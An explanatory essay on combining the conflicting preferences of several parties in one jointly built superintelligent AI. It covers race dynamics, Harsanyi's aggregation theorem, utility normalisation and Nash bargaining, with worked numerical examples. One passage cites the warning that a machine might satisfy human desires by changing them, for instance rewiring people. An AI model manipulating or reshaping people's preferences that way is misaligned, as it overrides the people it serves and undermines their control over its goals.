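# Combining the preferences of people with different goals in a superintelligent AI

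## The problem: partners who agree to build one AI but not on what it should do

Preference aggregation means turning the wishes of several people or groups into one decision. It becomes a problem for artificial intelligence whenever one system has to serve parties who want different things from it, a party being any person, company or state whose preferences the AI should take into account. For example, two spouses may give a household robot conflicting orders, or two governments may share a system that could shape the future of both. The governments' case is harder because their system might be a superintelligence, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. The couple can return their robot, but governments that give a superintelligence bad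 instructions may not get the chance to revise them.

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns the preferences of several parties into one choice, ranking or policy. Examples include majority voting and adding up everyone's benefit. Economists call the study of these rules social choice. The Marquis de Condorcet wrote about voting in 1785, and most modern work in the field goes back to a 1951 book by Kenneth Arrow. Bargaining theory, a related field that John Nash pioneered in 1950, studies what people will agree to when each can refuse.

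An AI that starts out under one stakeholder's control can later come under the control of several. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) distinguishes "single/single delegation", in which one stakeholder directs one AI, from "multi/single delegation", in which several do, and describes pressures that push the first towards the second. Once a method exists for making a powerful AI do what one stakeholder wants, others will have reason to seek a share of the control, and founders who were initially united may come into conflict.

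Some projects have several owners from the start. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture of European countries that has more than €1 billion in initial funding and is planned to start in the second quarter of 2027. The United States and China are far from starting a joint project like this. President Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he and Xi Jinping "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI, though jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's record of the meeting adds little detail.

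### A deal has to beat separate projects

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) gives a reason for partners to discuss fairness before they build a joint AI. Suppose two nations, allies or adversaries, are considering such a system. If they cannot agree well enough on its policy, each may prefer to build its own, which could lead to an arms race that leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. What the joint system "ought" to do is then moot, because "the jointly owned system will not exist in the first place". Parties also tend to abandon difficult or complicated bargaining, so a simple rule has some advantage over a slightly fairer one that is too complicated to work out.

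A party's fallback is what it gets if the talks fail. Bargaining theorists call this the disagreement point, and Critch uses the negotiators' term BATNA, for "best alternative to negotiated agreement". A party that knows its own interests will not sign a deal worth less to it than its fallback. For builders of advanced AI, the likely fallback is a race, so the range of deals that every party would accept depends largely on how bad a race would be.

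Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, put this in a form that one can calculate with. Two profit-seeking firms each choose a speed of development, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), while safety advances at a fixed rate *g* somewhere in between. Whenever the leading firm's capability outruns safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. Keeping pace with safety then pays them at least as well as racing for ever if

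λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Here λ is the disaster rate that racing brings, expressed as a single constant. α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down. If the safe pace is half of full speed, and both firms racing at full speed would raise profits by 10 percent a year, racing stops being worthwhile once its disaster rate passes 5 percent a year. The firms may still race, because over a middle range of risk both racing and restraint are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most capable systems for a while.

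Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about two states that choose between racing and pausing. They assume that a race carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers, and ask how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of winning safely, before a state prefers to pause. If the perceived harm is great enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it is small and the states are nearly tied, both race. In between, in a region the paper calls "Trust", both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears pausing alone.

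*Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and concludes that racing towards artificial general intelligence is in nobody's self-interest, partly because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. Neither model supports such a broad conclusion, since in both a self-interested player will race under some conditions. The models also leave out the option of building an AI jointly, but they help to estimate how well each party would expect to do without a joint project. Those expectations can differ. A front-runner that thinks a race is safe and winnable will ask more of a joint project than a laggard that expects a catastrophe.

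### Three partners and three plans

Ana, Ben and Chloe each prefer a joint AI to none. They have found three plans for what it should do, and they disagree about which is best.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Plan Q | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Plan R | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column is a utility function, a set of numbers that represent how strongly a party prefers outcomes, including gambles between them. Economists call a gamble with stated probabilities a lottery, and the numbers get their meaning from how a party ranks lotteries. A lottery's value to a party is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Ana's 5 for plan Q is halfway between her 0 for no deal and her 10 for plan P, so she would be just as happy with Q for certain as with a coin toss between P and no deal. Chloe also has a 5 for Q, but her best plan,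 R, is worth 7 to her, so she would trade Q only for a lottery that gave her at least a 5/7 chance of R and no deal otherwise.

The partners can also agree to a lottery. Critch assumes that the AI can draw a random number before it first acts, use it to pick one of several policies, and then follow that policy permanently. A coin toss between P and R would be worth 5.5 to Ana, 5.5 to Ben and 4 to Chloe.

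Real rivals already face lotteries of this kind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a binding promise between the United States and China that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. It argues that both could want such a promise because each values a guaranteed 20 percent of future power above a 20 percent chance of all of it. This means that a fifth of the power gives each country more than a fifth of the utility of having it all. The two would have to bind themselves while the winner is still unknown, because the winner would hold all the power and have no further reason to share. They would also need a way to enforce the promise, which the paper describes as possible only "in principle".

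The figures in the table do not show that Ana gains more from P than Chloe gains from R. Multiplying every number in Ana's column by ten would not change any of her choices, even between gambles, because the size of the units is arbitrary. Saying that her 10 outweighs Chloe's 7 requires an interpersonal comparison, which is a judgment that one party gains more from something than another does. Ana's and Chloe's choices alone cannot show whether that judgment is right. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, count such comparisons among the difficulties for any machine that chooses by the value of outcomes.

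A choice is Pareto optimal if no available alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. Checking this doesn't require comparing one person's gains with another's. All three plans are better than no deal for everyone, but none is better than another for everyone. Moving from P to Q or from Q to R makes Ana worse off, and moving back towards P makes Chloe worse off. Pareto optimality therefore rules out wasteful choices but doesn't settle which of the three plans to adopt. Critch points out that a policy of maximising one player's utility with no regard for the other is also Pareto optimal, and no one would expect two nations to agree on it.

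The fallback row rules out a plan only when somebody has a better alternative. Suppose Chloe could run a small project alone that was worth 2 to her. She would then refuse Plan P, which gives her 1, however much Ana liked it. That gives Chloe an incentive to exaggerate what she could do alone, and Critch lists getting honest answers among the problems that a workable negotiation framework still has to solve. The table also assumes that the three agree about the facts, which Critch's main theorem does not.

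### Who counts, how to measure them, and how to combine the results

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Seth Baum, 2020) argues that designers can't avoid ethical choices by having an AI take its values from society. They still have to decide whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). One proposal for taking an AI's values from society is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI would do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had thought longer.

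Standing determines whose values the AI takes into account. Giving standing to "humanity" leaves open whether children count, and about a quarter of the world's people were under 15 when Baum wrote. It also leaves open whether to count future generations, who could vastly outnumber everyone now alive. Animals have interests but no opinions on policy. If each AI has standing, anyone who can copy AIs can outvote the human race. The choice matters even for a self-driving car. If the car learns how to drive only from its passengers, it gives no standing to the people who breathe its exhaust, and Baum cites a study in which energy use per mile varied by 13 percent depending on how the car drove.

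By Critch's argument, a project must satisfy those who could otherwise build their own AI or start a race. Children, future people and livestock can do neither, so a deal can satisfy every signatory and still ignore most of those it affects, unless a signatory happens to care about them.

Measuring preferences is no easier, since people do not have a finished utility function. Baum points to a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The annual discount rates ranged from −6 percent, at which later gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains count for nothing. Much of the spread seems to come from differences in method. Similarly, an AI that watched an environmentalist drive fast would conclude that she values speed, but if it gave her a questionnaire, it would conclude that she values clean air. If the party is a state, someone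 must first work out what the state's preference is, which is itself an aggregation problem.

Muehlhauser and Helm add that a person's preferences are often incoherent, so no world could satisfy them all. They warn that the easiest way for a machine to satisfy human desires might therefore be to change them, for instance by rewiring people to want only to lie on the ground. Partners would have to say whether the AI should serve the preferences they had when they signed or the ones they develop later. If they choose their later preferences, they would also have to say what the AI may do to influence them.

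Voting theory mostly aggregates rankings, which leave out how much people care. Yudkowsky suggested that a muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might give way to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. Baum observes that following this suggestion requires measuring the strength of preferences and comparing it between people, which brings back the problem of comparing Ana's 10 with Chloe's 7. Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade for anything. If one person thinks heavy pollution is absolutely forbidden and another thinks the same of any limit on driving, their preferences are infinitely strong in opposite directions. Capping the strength of preferences would resolve the conflict but misrepresent both people.

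Designers can also adopt an aggregation rule without noticing. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, so the people who talked most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities. Baum thinks one vote per person might have worked better.

Baum argues that the designers cannot leave these choices to the AI, because any procedure it used to decide whose views count would already include some views and leave out others. Similarly, women in the United States and other countries first gained the vote because men, who already had political power, voted to give it to them. He concludes that the case for drawing an AI's values from society is weaker than it looks, and that designers might do as well to choose an ethical view themselves and defend it. That option is of little use to partners who disagree about which ethical view is right. They need a rule for combining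 their views for practical reasons, whatever its moral standing, but they still have to make the choices Baum describes and cannot attribute them to the rule.

### Combining considerations and combining people

A single person also has to combine consequences, duties, rights and other considerations into one evaluation. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) calls this moral aggregation, and uses social aggregation for combining the judgments or preferences of different people.

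One example is a content-moderation system that has to decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War, which shows a naked, injured child and is also an important historical document. If the system counts the considerations for each option, there is one for removing the picture (protecting children) and two for leaving it up (it is in the public domain, and it is part of the historical record). If the system compares only the most decisive consideration for each option, the two can tie. The answer therefore depends on the method even before anyone votes. Polling users about the picture would be a separate step with its own methods.

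In the three-partner example, each partner had already combined their own values into a score for each plan before the table was made. Ana's 10 for plan P may combine profit, safety and concern for her grandchildren, in proportions known only to her. An aggregation rule uses that score as given, so any mistake in her reasoning carries over into the result. Baum and Slavkovik argue that alignment researchers often turn to social aggregation hoping to avoid unresolved moral questions, but still face those questions when they choose who is a stakeholder, how much each input weighs and which procedure to use.

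They also doubt that every decision should be made by pooling preferences. Someone who objects to nudity may want a phone that blocks such pictures, and the average opinion of all phone users isn't obviously relevant to that choice. Partners in a joint AI could likewise leave some matters to each party alone, or divide what the AI produces without first agreeing on a common goal. The forum post *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* lists two separate open problems: how an AI should aggregate its users' preferences, and how to distribute the benefits of artificial general intelligence.

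## Adding up utilities with fixed weights: Harsanyi's theorem

The simplest way to combine the scores that Ana, Ben and Chloe give the three plans is to add them. Plan P then totals 16, plan Q 15 and plan R 14, so the AI would carry out P. A utilitarian would do the same if the scores measured well-being, since utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. For a long time they said little about why well-being should be added rather than combined in some other way. Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) set out conditions on choice under risk and showed that anyone who accepts them must rank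 outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Applied to a joint AI, the theorem has three premises:

1. Each party's preferences between lotteries obey expected utility theory.
2. The AI's preferences between lotteries obey it too.
3. The AI respects unanimity. If every party finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the AI, and if some party also finds it better, the AI prefers it.

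Expected utility theory rests on four axioms. A person can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and the comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity). If someone prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and another is worse (continuity). A preference between two lotteries stays the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third (independence). People who obey these axioms choose as if they were maximising expected utility, which is why the partners' preferences can be written as a table of numbers.

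If all three premises hold, the AI's utility for any plan is, up to a constant,

*U* = *a* × (Ana's utility) + *b* × (Ben's utility) + *c* × (Chloe's utility),

where the weights *a*, *b* and *c* are the same for every plan. The lotteries come with stated probabilities, so the theorem assumes that nobody disputes the odds.

Pivato shows in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* that the exact form of the unanimity premise matters. If the AI only has to be indifferent whenever everyone else is, some weights may be negative, and the AI could treat one party's gain as a loss. The stronger premise above allows positive weights for everyone. If, for each party, there are also two lotteries between which only that party has a preference, the AI's preferences determine the weights up to a common multiple. The three partners meet this condition. For example, Ben and Chloe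 are each indifferent between plan Q for certain and a lottery with 29 tickets, of which 5 lead to plan P, 20 to plan R and 4 to no deal, while Ana much prefers Q.

### Why the premises lead to a sum

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem using an example in which two people, Ann and Bob, receive fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, and on each person's own scale a banana is worth 1 and a coconut 0. An apple is worth *a* to Ann, and a strawberry is worth *s* to Bob. The AI has to work out the value, *x*, of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, on a scale where giving them a banana each is worth 1 and giving them a coconut each is worth 0.

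A coin toss could decide who gets which fruit in two ways. In the matched toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, while tails gives both coconuts. In the split toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Either way, Ann has a half chance of an apple and Bob has a half chance of a strawberry. Both are therefore indifferent between the tosses, and an AI that respects unanimity must be indifferent too.

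The matched toss is worth *x*/2 to the AI, because two coconuts count for nothing. To value the split toss, suppose first that Bob has a coconut whatever happens. Only Ann's fruit is then at stake, and she is indifferent between an apple and a chance *a* of a banana. If the AI puts the value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob at *w*, an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob must be worth *aw*. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth *sv*, where *v* is the value of a banana for Bob alone. The split toss is worth the average of the two. Setting the tosses equal gives

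*x* = *aw* + *sv*,

which is a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's.

This version of the proof assumes that the AI can combine any fruit for Ann with any fruit for Bob. Other proofs don't need this assumption, but they use harder algebra and don't always give unique weights. The premises don't determine the weights *w* and *v*, which measure how much the AI values moving each person from their worst fruit to their best.

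### Must a Friendly AI add utilities?

The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to a "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence designed to benefit humanity. Many people dislike the idea of such an AI adding up utilities, but the post says they had "better learn to like it". If the AI has coherent preferences but does not maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, it may pick an option that is worse for everyone than another available option.

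A bonus for equality has this effect. Suppose Ann and Bob's AI prefers the matched toss to the split one because the matched toss leaves them equal. If that preference is strong enough, the AI will still choose the matched toss when its chance of heads drops to 49 percent, even though Ann and Bob would both prefer the split toss, which gives each of them a 50 percent chance. The post concludes that designers should leave the bonus out. It also claims that equality is valuable only because people are averse to risk, and that their utility functions already reflect this aversion. The theorem doesn't depend on the claim that equality matters only because of risk aversion, which is doubtful because people also object to inequalities that involve no risk to anyone.

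In the comments, one reader replied that people can reject a theorem's conclusion as long as they say which premise they reject. Another gave a case in which the parties have good reason to reject premise 2. One agent cares only about turning at least 90 percent of the universe into paperclips, and another cares only about turning at least 90 percent into staples. Without a joint AI they would fight, and each would have a 30 percent chance of winning. Neither would agree to an AI that was certain to serve the other, but both would gain from one that tossed a fair coin to decide which of them to serve, because each would then have a 50 percent chance of getting what it wants.

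An expected-utility maximiser can never strictly prefer that coin toss to both of its outcomes, because the average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one. An AI that gives the agents equal weight will be indifferent between paperclips, staples and the toss, even though the toss is the only deal both agents would accept. If it gives one agent slightly more weight, it will choose the outcome that agent prefers.

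The agents can keep the weighted sum by tossing the coin before the AI starts and then running an AI that maximises the winner's utility. That AI satisfies every axiom, and each agent had an even chance of winning when they agreed to the toss. The commenter who gave the example accepted that this works but found it unsatisfying, because the agents have found the fair compromise themselves and the AI's utility function does not contain it.

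A related exchange concerned AIs that decide by negotiation between delegates. If lotteries are available, any Pareto optimal choice also maximises some weighted sum of utilities, so one could describe the negotiated result afterwards as maximising such a sum. A commenter compared this to saying that every calculation whose answer is a whole number above 1 is really a multiplication of primes. The description is correct, but the negotiators agreed on an outcome without first setting weights, and someone else could work out the weights from that outcome. Harsanyi's theorem therefore limits the goals a coherent AI can have once it is running, but the partners can still choose its weights by bargaining, voting or drawing lots.

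The post also assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. If the AI counted whoever was alive at the time, people could gain influence by having more children who shared their views, or by killing those who disagreed. The post's author suggested counting everyone alive at a set date, but if that date were announced in advance, people could still do either before it arrived.

### Does the sum measure welfare?

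Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote his verdict that the result is "primarily a representation theorem". The utilities in the sum describe how people choose between gambles, but a utilitarian wants to add up how well off people are, which may be a different quantity.

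For example, Ana's scores of 10 for P and 5 for Q could mean that Q makes her half as well off as P does. They could also mean that Q makes her only a quarter as well off and that she dislikes risk. This would be the case if her utility were the square root of her well-being, with P giving her 100 units of well-being and Q giving her 25.

The difference affects what the AI does. Suppose one outcome gives two people 5 units of well-being each, and another gives 10 to one and none to the other. Total well-being is the same, but if utility is the square root of well-being, total utility is about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one. An AI that maximised the sum of utilities would then favour the worse off, as the view philosophers call prioritarianism recommends. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that, by Harsanyi's theorem, if people should be neutral about risks to their own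 well-being, the AI should be neutral about how well-being is distributed, and if people should be cautious, the AI should give priority to the worse off.

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen with the independent measure of welfare he asked for. They imagine a utilitarian who has never thought about risk and ranks outcomes that involve no risk by adding up people's welfare. They then suppose that this person can extend the ranking to lotteries while keeping to Harsanyi's premises. Harsanyi's theorem then applies, so the same ranking of outcomes follows from two different sums, one of welfare and one of the utilities that people reveal in gambles. If people's interests vary enough, the two sums can agree on every comparison only if each person's utility is their welfare multiplied by a constant, possibly plus another constant. The square root fails this test, because 5 and 5 have the same sum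 as 10 and 0, but their square roots do not.

Once welfare and utility match in this way, anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must also maximise a weighted sum of real welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that the weights are equal, as a utilitarian would want, and that it assumes from the start that welfare can be measured and added. The proof answers the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but it doesn't show that utilitarianism is true.

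In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She argues that before decision theory, people could say which of two lives was better but had no settled meaning for "twice as well off". Harsanyi therefore could not have confused his utilities with an established quantity, and they gave the phrase one reasonable meaning. If Greaves is right, the dispute with Sen is largely about words.

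Sen's objection matters less to Ana, Ben and Chloe than to moral philosophers, because the three want an AI that acts on their preferences. Their utilities describe those preferences, whether or not the utilities also track well-being. But the objection does mean that Ana can't claim that P, with its total of 16, makes the three of them best off.

### Diamond's objection: a fair lottery can be better than any of its outcomes

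In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond questioned whether a chooser acting for several people should obey expected utility theory. A commenter on the Friendly AI post made the same point with the example of six people who want one indivisible slice of pie. Rolling a die seems fairer than handing the slice to one of them, even though one person eats and five go without either way. An expected-utility maximiser assigns no extra value to the roll. If one of the six likes pie slightly more than the rest and the AI weighs everyone alike, it will give that person the slice every time.

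If it makes no difference whether Ann or Bob gets the slice, the independence axiom implies that a coin toss between them is just as good as giving it to Ann outright. Diamond objects that the toss is better because it gives Bob a chance. Greaves lists this objection among the doubts about whether axioms that suit a single person's choices also suit a ranking made on behalf of many people.

Defenders of the axioms usually reply that the description of the outcomes leaves out how the recipient was chosen. "Ann gets the pie after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the pie because someone picked her" are different outcomes, and if fairness matters, the first is better. The toss then leads only to fair outcomes, and an AI can prefer it without breaking any axiom.

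That reply works most easily when the parties themselves care about fairness. Suppose Chloe resents having plan P imposed on her but would accept it more readily after losing a fair draw. Her utility for P might be 2 after a draw rather than 1, and the sum would include that difference. If none of the parties minds how the choice is made, the AI's designers have to add the fairness bonus themselves, and it can lead to choices that every party likes less, just as a bonus for equality can. The reply also makes the axioms harder to test, because one can explain away almost any violation by describing the outcomes in more detail. It also fits poorly with the fruit proof, which requires that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another. If Ann's outcome is "an apple after a fair coin toss", it can't be combined with an outcome for someone else in which nobody tossed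 a coin.

Another answer in the same comments drops the requirement that the AI obey expected utility theory and considers many choices together. Suppose option A gives two people utilities of 0 and 4, option B gives them 1 each, and option C gives them 4 and 0. The AI will have to choose either between A and B or between B and C, with equal probability. If it always protects the worse-off person, it chooses B both times, and each person can expect 1. If it adds utilities, it chooses A in one case and C in the other, and each can expect 2. Both people would therefore prefer, beforehand, an AI that adds utilities. This is a good argument for addition when gains and losses even out over many decisions. It is weaker when a superintelligence makes one decision that settles most of what follows, since whoever loses that decision may never be compensated.

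### The weights decide which plan wins

Even partners who accept all of Harsanyi's premises have to choose the weights, and in the example any of the three plans can win depending on that choice. With equal weights on the original scores, P wins. If the partners scale each person's scores so that that person's best plan is worth 1 and no deal is worth 0, R wins. If they keep the original scores but multiply Chloe's by 1.4, Q wins.

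| What the AI adds up | Plan P | Plan Q | Plan R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as given | **16** | 15 | 14 |
| Scores with each party's best plan set to 1 | 1.98 | 2.05 | **2.10** |
| Scores as given, with Chloe's multiplied by 1.4 | 16.4 | **17** | 16.8 |

P wins in the first row largely because Ana's highest score is 10 and Chloe's is only 7, although the units are arbitrary. In the second row, Ana no longer has that advantage, and Ben, whose scores run from 5 to 6, helps R win narrowly.

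Harsanyi thought that people can't avoid comparing different people's utilities. He drew an analogy with probability. Someone who chooses coherently under uncertainty acts as if they had assigned a probability to every possibility, even when they have little evidence. Similarly, an AI that satisfies the premises acts as if it had compared Ana's gains with Chloe's, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

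Impartiality would help the partners set the weights if they could compare levels of well-being directly. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Together with Harsanyi's premises, this principle requires the AI to put everyone on the same scale with the same weight. But the partners can't apply it until they can tell whether Ana under one plan is as well off as Chloe under another. Without that comparison, they would argue over weights instead of plans. As one participant in the Friendly AI discussion noted, each party could insist on a scale that is "blatantly biased" in its own favour.

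### Range and variance normalisation

The parties can limit that argument by agreeing on a formula for the scales before anyone knows which plan it will favour. Normalisation means rescaling each party's utilities to a common standard before combining them. Range normalisation sets every party's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. Variance normalisation divides each party's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, so that every party's utilities have the same variance (the square of the standard deviation).

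Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare these and several other methods in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and has to weigh the theories' verdicts against each other, but the same mathematics applies to parties with different preferences. They look for the method that gives everyone an "equal say".

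Their main objection to range normalisation is that it favours anyone who sorts options into two groups. They imagine Sophie, who is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the world can be no better than ten billion happy lives and no worse than ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1 percent to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalisation treats one lie under the strict theory as equal in badness to ten billion lives of agony under the utilitarian one. Saving a family makes only a tiny difference on the utilitarian scale, so under range normalisation Sophie should tell the truth. In a joint AI project, a party that called every plan either acceptable or unacceptable would have the same advantage. It would use its full weight in nearly every dispute, while parties that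 made finer distinctions would use only a fraction of theirs.

Variance normalisation reduces this advantage, because someone who places half the options at each extreme has a large variance, so their utilities are scaled down more. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two general arguments for it. The first is that a party that is indifferent between all options has no influence, so a party's say can be measured by how far its utilities are from indifference. Giving every party an equal say then means equalising variance if distance is measured in the ordinary geometric way, or equalising range if only the largest deviation counts. The second is that variance normalisation is the only method under which all parties could expect to gain equally, each on its own scale, from a very small increase in their weight. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that it is the best of the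 methods they studied. Economists continue to propose others, and *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) presents one that builds on Harsanyi's approach.

In the example both methods choose R. Dividing each partner's utilities by their standard deviation across the table's four rows, including no deal, gives totals of 5.02 for P, 5.15 for Q and 5.26 for R. But the result depends on which options the partners list. Suppose someone adds a plan S that is worth 0 to Ana and Ben and −10 to Chloe. This widens the range of Chloe's utilities, so her preference for R over P counts for less after normalisation. Under range normalisation the totals become 2.48 for P, 2.22 for Q and 2.10 for R, so P wins. P also wins under variance normalisation. Whoever draws up the list could therefore change the outcome by adding a plan that has no chance of being chosen.

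The partners can also gain by lying. Under range normalisation with the original list, R wins and Ana gets 1. If she claims that Q is as good for her as P, and that R is no better than no deal, Q wins with 2.55 and she gets 5. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that every normalisation that leads to Pareto optimal choices is vulnerable both to lying and to irrelevant options, unless it makes one party a dictator.

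### The man who cares about one outcome

Thomas Cederborg has raised a more extreme objection to variance normalisation. Suppose a man assigns a utility of 1 to one exact outcome and 0 to every other. If the list of outcomes is long, nearly all of his utilities are the same, so their variance is tiny. Variance normalisation then multiplies his utilities by a very large number.

If the list contains *N* outcomes and each counts equally, his standard deviation is about 1/√*N*, so after normalisation his outcome is worth about √*N* more to him than any other. An ordinary person who likes half of the outcomes and dislikes the other half, all to the same degree, has a standard deviation of ½, so the difference between a good outcome and a bad one is 2 after normalisation. On a list of a million outcomes, the man's preference is worth 1,000, as much as those of 500 ordinary people combined.

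To outvote eight billion people who all dislike his outcome, the man needs √*N* to exceed 16 billion, which takes a list of about 2.6 × 10²⁰ outcomes. That is a small number for a description of the future, since 68 independent yes-or-no questions already distinguish more. An AI that used variance normalisation on such a list would give the man what he wanted, even if everyone else would suffer for it.

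The man prevails over billions of people only because their influence is spread across all the other distinctions they care about. Somebody who objected to his outcome and cared about nothing else would have the same tiny variance and would cancel him out exactly, and two such people would defeat him.

The effect also depends on which options the partners count. If they count only plans P, Q and R, Ben cares about only one option, since he scores P and Q equally and prefers R. After normalisation, his preference for R is 2.12, less than the 2.44 between Ana's best and worst plans. With three options, caring about only one brings no advantage. If the partners also count no deal, Ben's preference for R over P shrinks to 0.43, because most of his variance now comes from preferring any deal to none.

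A person's influence also depends on how finely the list divides the world into outcomes. If the man wants a gold statue on a certain hill and doesn't care about the weather, the list could include his outcome once or split it into a thousand versions with different weather. Splitting it makes his outcome a thousand times more common on the list and cuts his influence by a factor of about 32, although neither he nor the world has changed. Splitting the outcomes he doesn't care about increases his influence. If the list leaves out his outcome, he has no influence.

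Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recognise that their method needs a way of weighting options. They reject the easy solution of normalising separately for each decision because it can lead to circular choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. They prefer to average over all the decisions that might arise, weighted by how likely each one seemed before any evidence came in. When the method is applied to several people, they must all use the same probabilities.

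This does not remove the man's advantage, because the less likely his outcome seems beforehand, the more weight his preference gets if it becomes available. If his outcome has one chance in a million, it is again worth about 1,000 to him. That could be fair over a long series of ordinary decisions, because he would have no say in almost all of them and a great deal in the rare one he cared about. But a superintelligence might be able to bring about almost any outcome on the list with its first important decision. The man would then get his one large vote immediately, and the billions would have no later decisions in which to use theirs.

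Range normalisation avoids the problem, since the man's preference can never be worth more than 1, and two people with equally strong objections outweigh it. The partners would then have to tolerate the advantage it gives to parties who divide everything into acceptable and unacceptable. Variance normalisation on a long list also invites a different lie from Ana's. Anyone with a favourite outcome could gain influence by pretending to care about nothing else. If everyone did this, the AI would choose the outcome that the most people named as their favourite.

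## Bargaining from a fallback: the Nash solution and its rivals

Range and variance normalisation measure each party's utilities against a list of options, so whoever writes the list can influence the result. Bargaining theory measures them against the fallback and looks at how much each party gains by signing. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, treated bargaining as a game between two people and derived its outcome from a few general assumptions. With three parties, the Nash solution is the feasible agreement that maximises

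(Ana's utility − her fallback) × (Ben's utility − his fallback) × (Chloe's utility − her fallback).

Each partner in the example gets 0 if there is no deal, so the products are 10 × 5 × 1 = 50 for plan P, 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 for plan Q and 1 × 6 × 7 = 42 for plan R. Q wins, although P has the largest total and R wins after normalisation.

A lottery does slightly better than Q. If the AI carries out P with probability *p* and Q otherwise, Ana can expect 5 + 5*p*, Ben 5 and Chloe 5 − 4*p*. The product of these is largest, at about 126.6, when *p* is 1/8, and adding any chance of R would lower it. The Nash solution is therefore P with probability 1/8 and Q with probability 7/8, which is worth 5.625 to Ana, 5 to Ben and 4.5 to Chloe.

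The product goes up whenever one party's gain rises by a larger percentage than another's falls. Starting from Q, moving one percentage point of probability to P raises Ana's gain by 1 percent and lowers Chloe's by 0.8 percent, so the product rises. Each further point adds a smaller percentage to Ana's gain and takes a larger percentage from Chloe's. The product peaks at *p* = 1/8, where the two percentages are equal.

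The rule needs no interpersonal comparison because percentages don't depend on units. Multiplying Ana's column by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the order of the plans unchanged. Adding a constant to her column also leaves the order unchanged, because her fallback shifts by the same amount.

### Why a product

Nash's argument rests on four axioms:

1. **Pareto optimality.** The parties choose a Pareto optimal deal.
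2. **Scale invariance.** Changing the units or the zero point of a party's utilities doesn't change the deal.
3. **Symmetry.** If the possible deals look the same from every party's position, everyone gains equally.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change their choice.

The example shows how these axioms lead to the product. Scale invariance allows new units in which each partner gains exactly 1 from the lottery between P and Q. In those units, the gains from P add up to 3, those from Q also add up to 3 and those from R to 2.93, so no lottery over the plans can have a total above 3. A larger, hypothetical set of deals includes every way of dividing a total gain of 3 or less. Swapping the partners leaves this set unchanged, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality they must choose the deal that gives each of them 1. Their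 real options all belong to the larger set and include that deal, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives they must choose it from the real options too. In the rescaled units, the Nash solution therefore gives the largest possible total and divides it equally.

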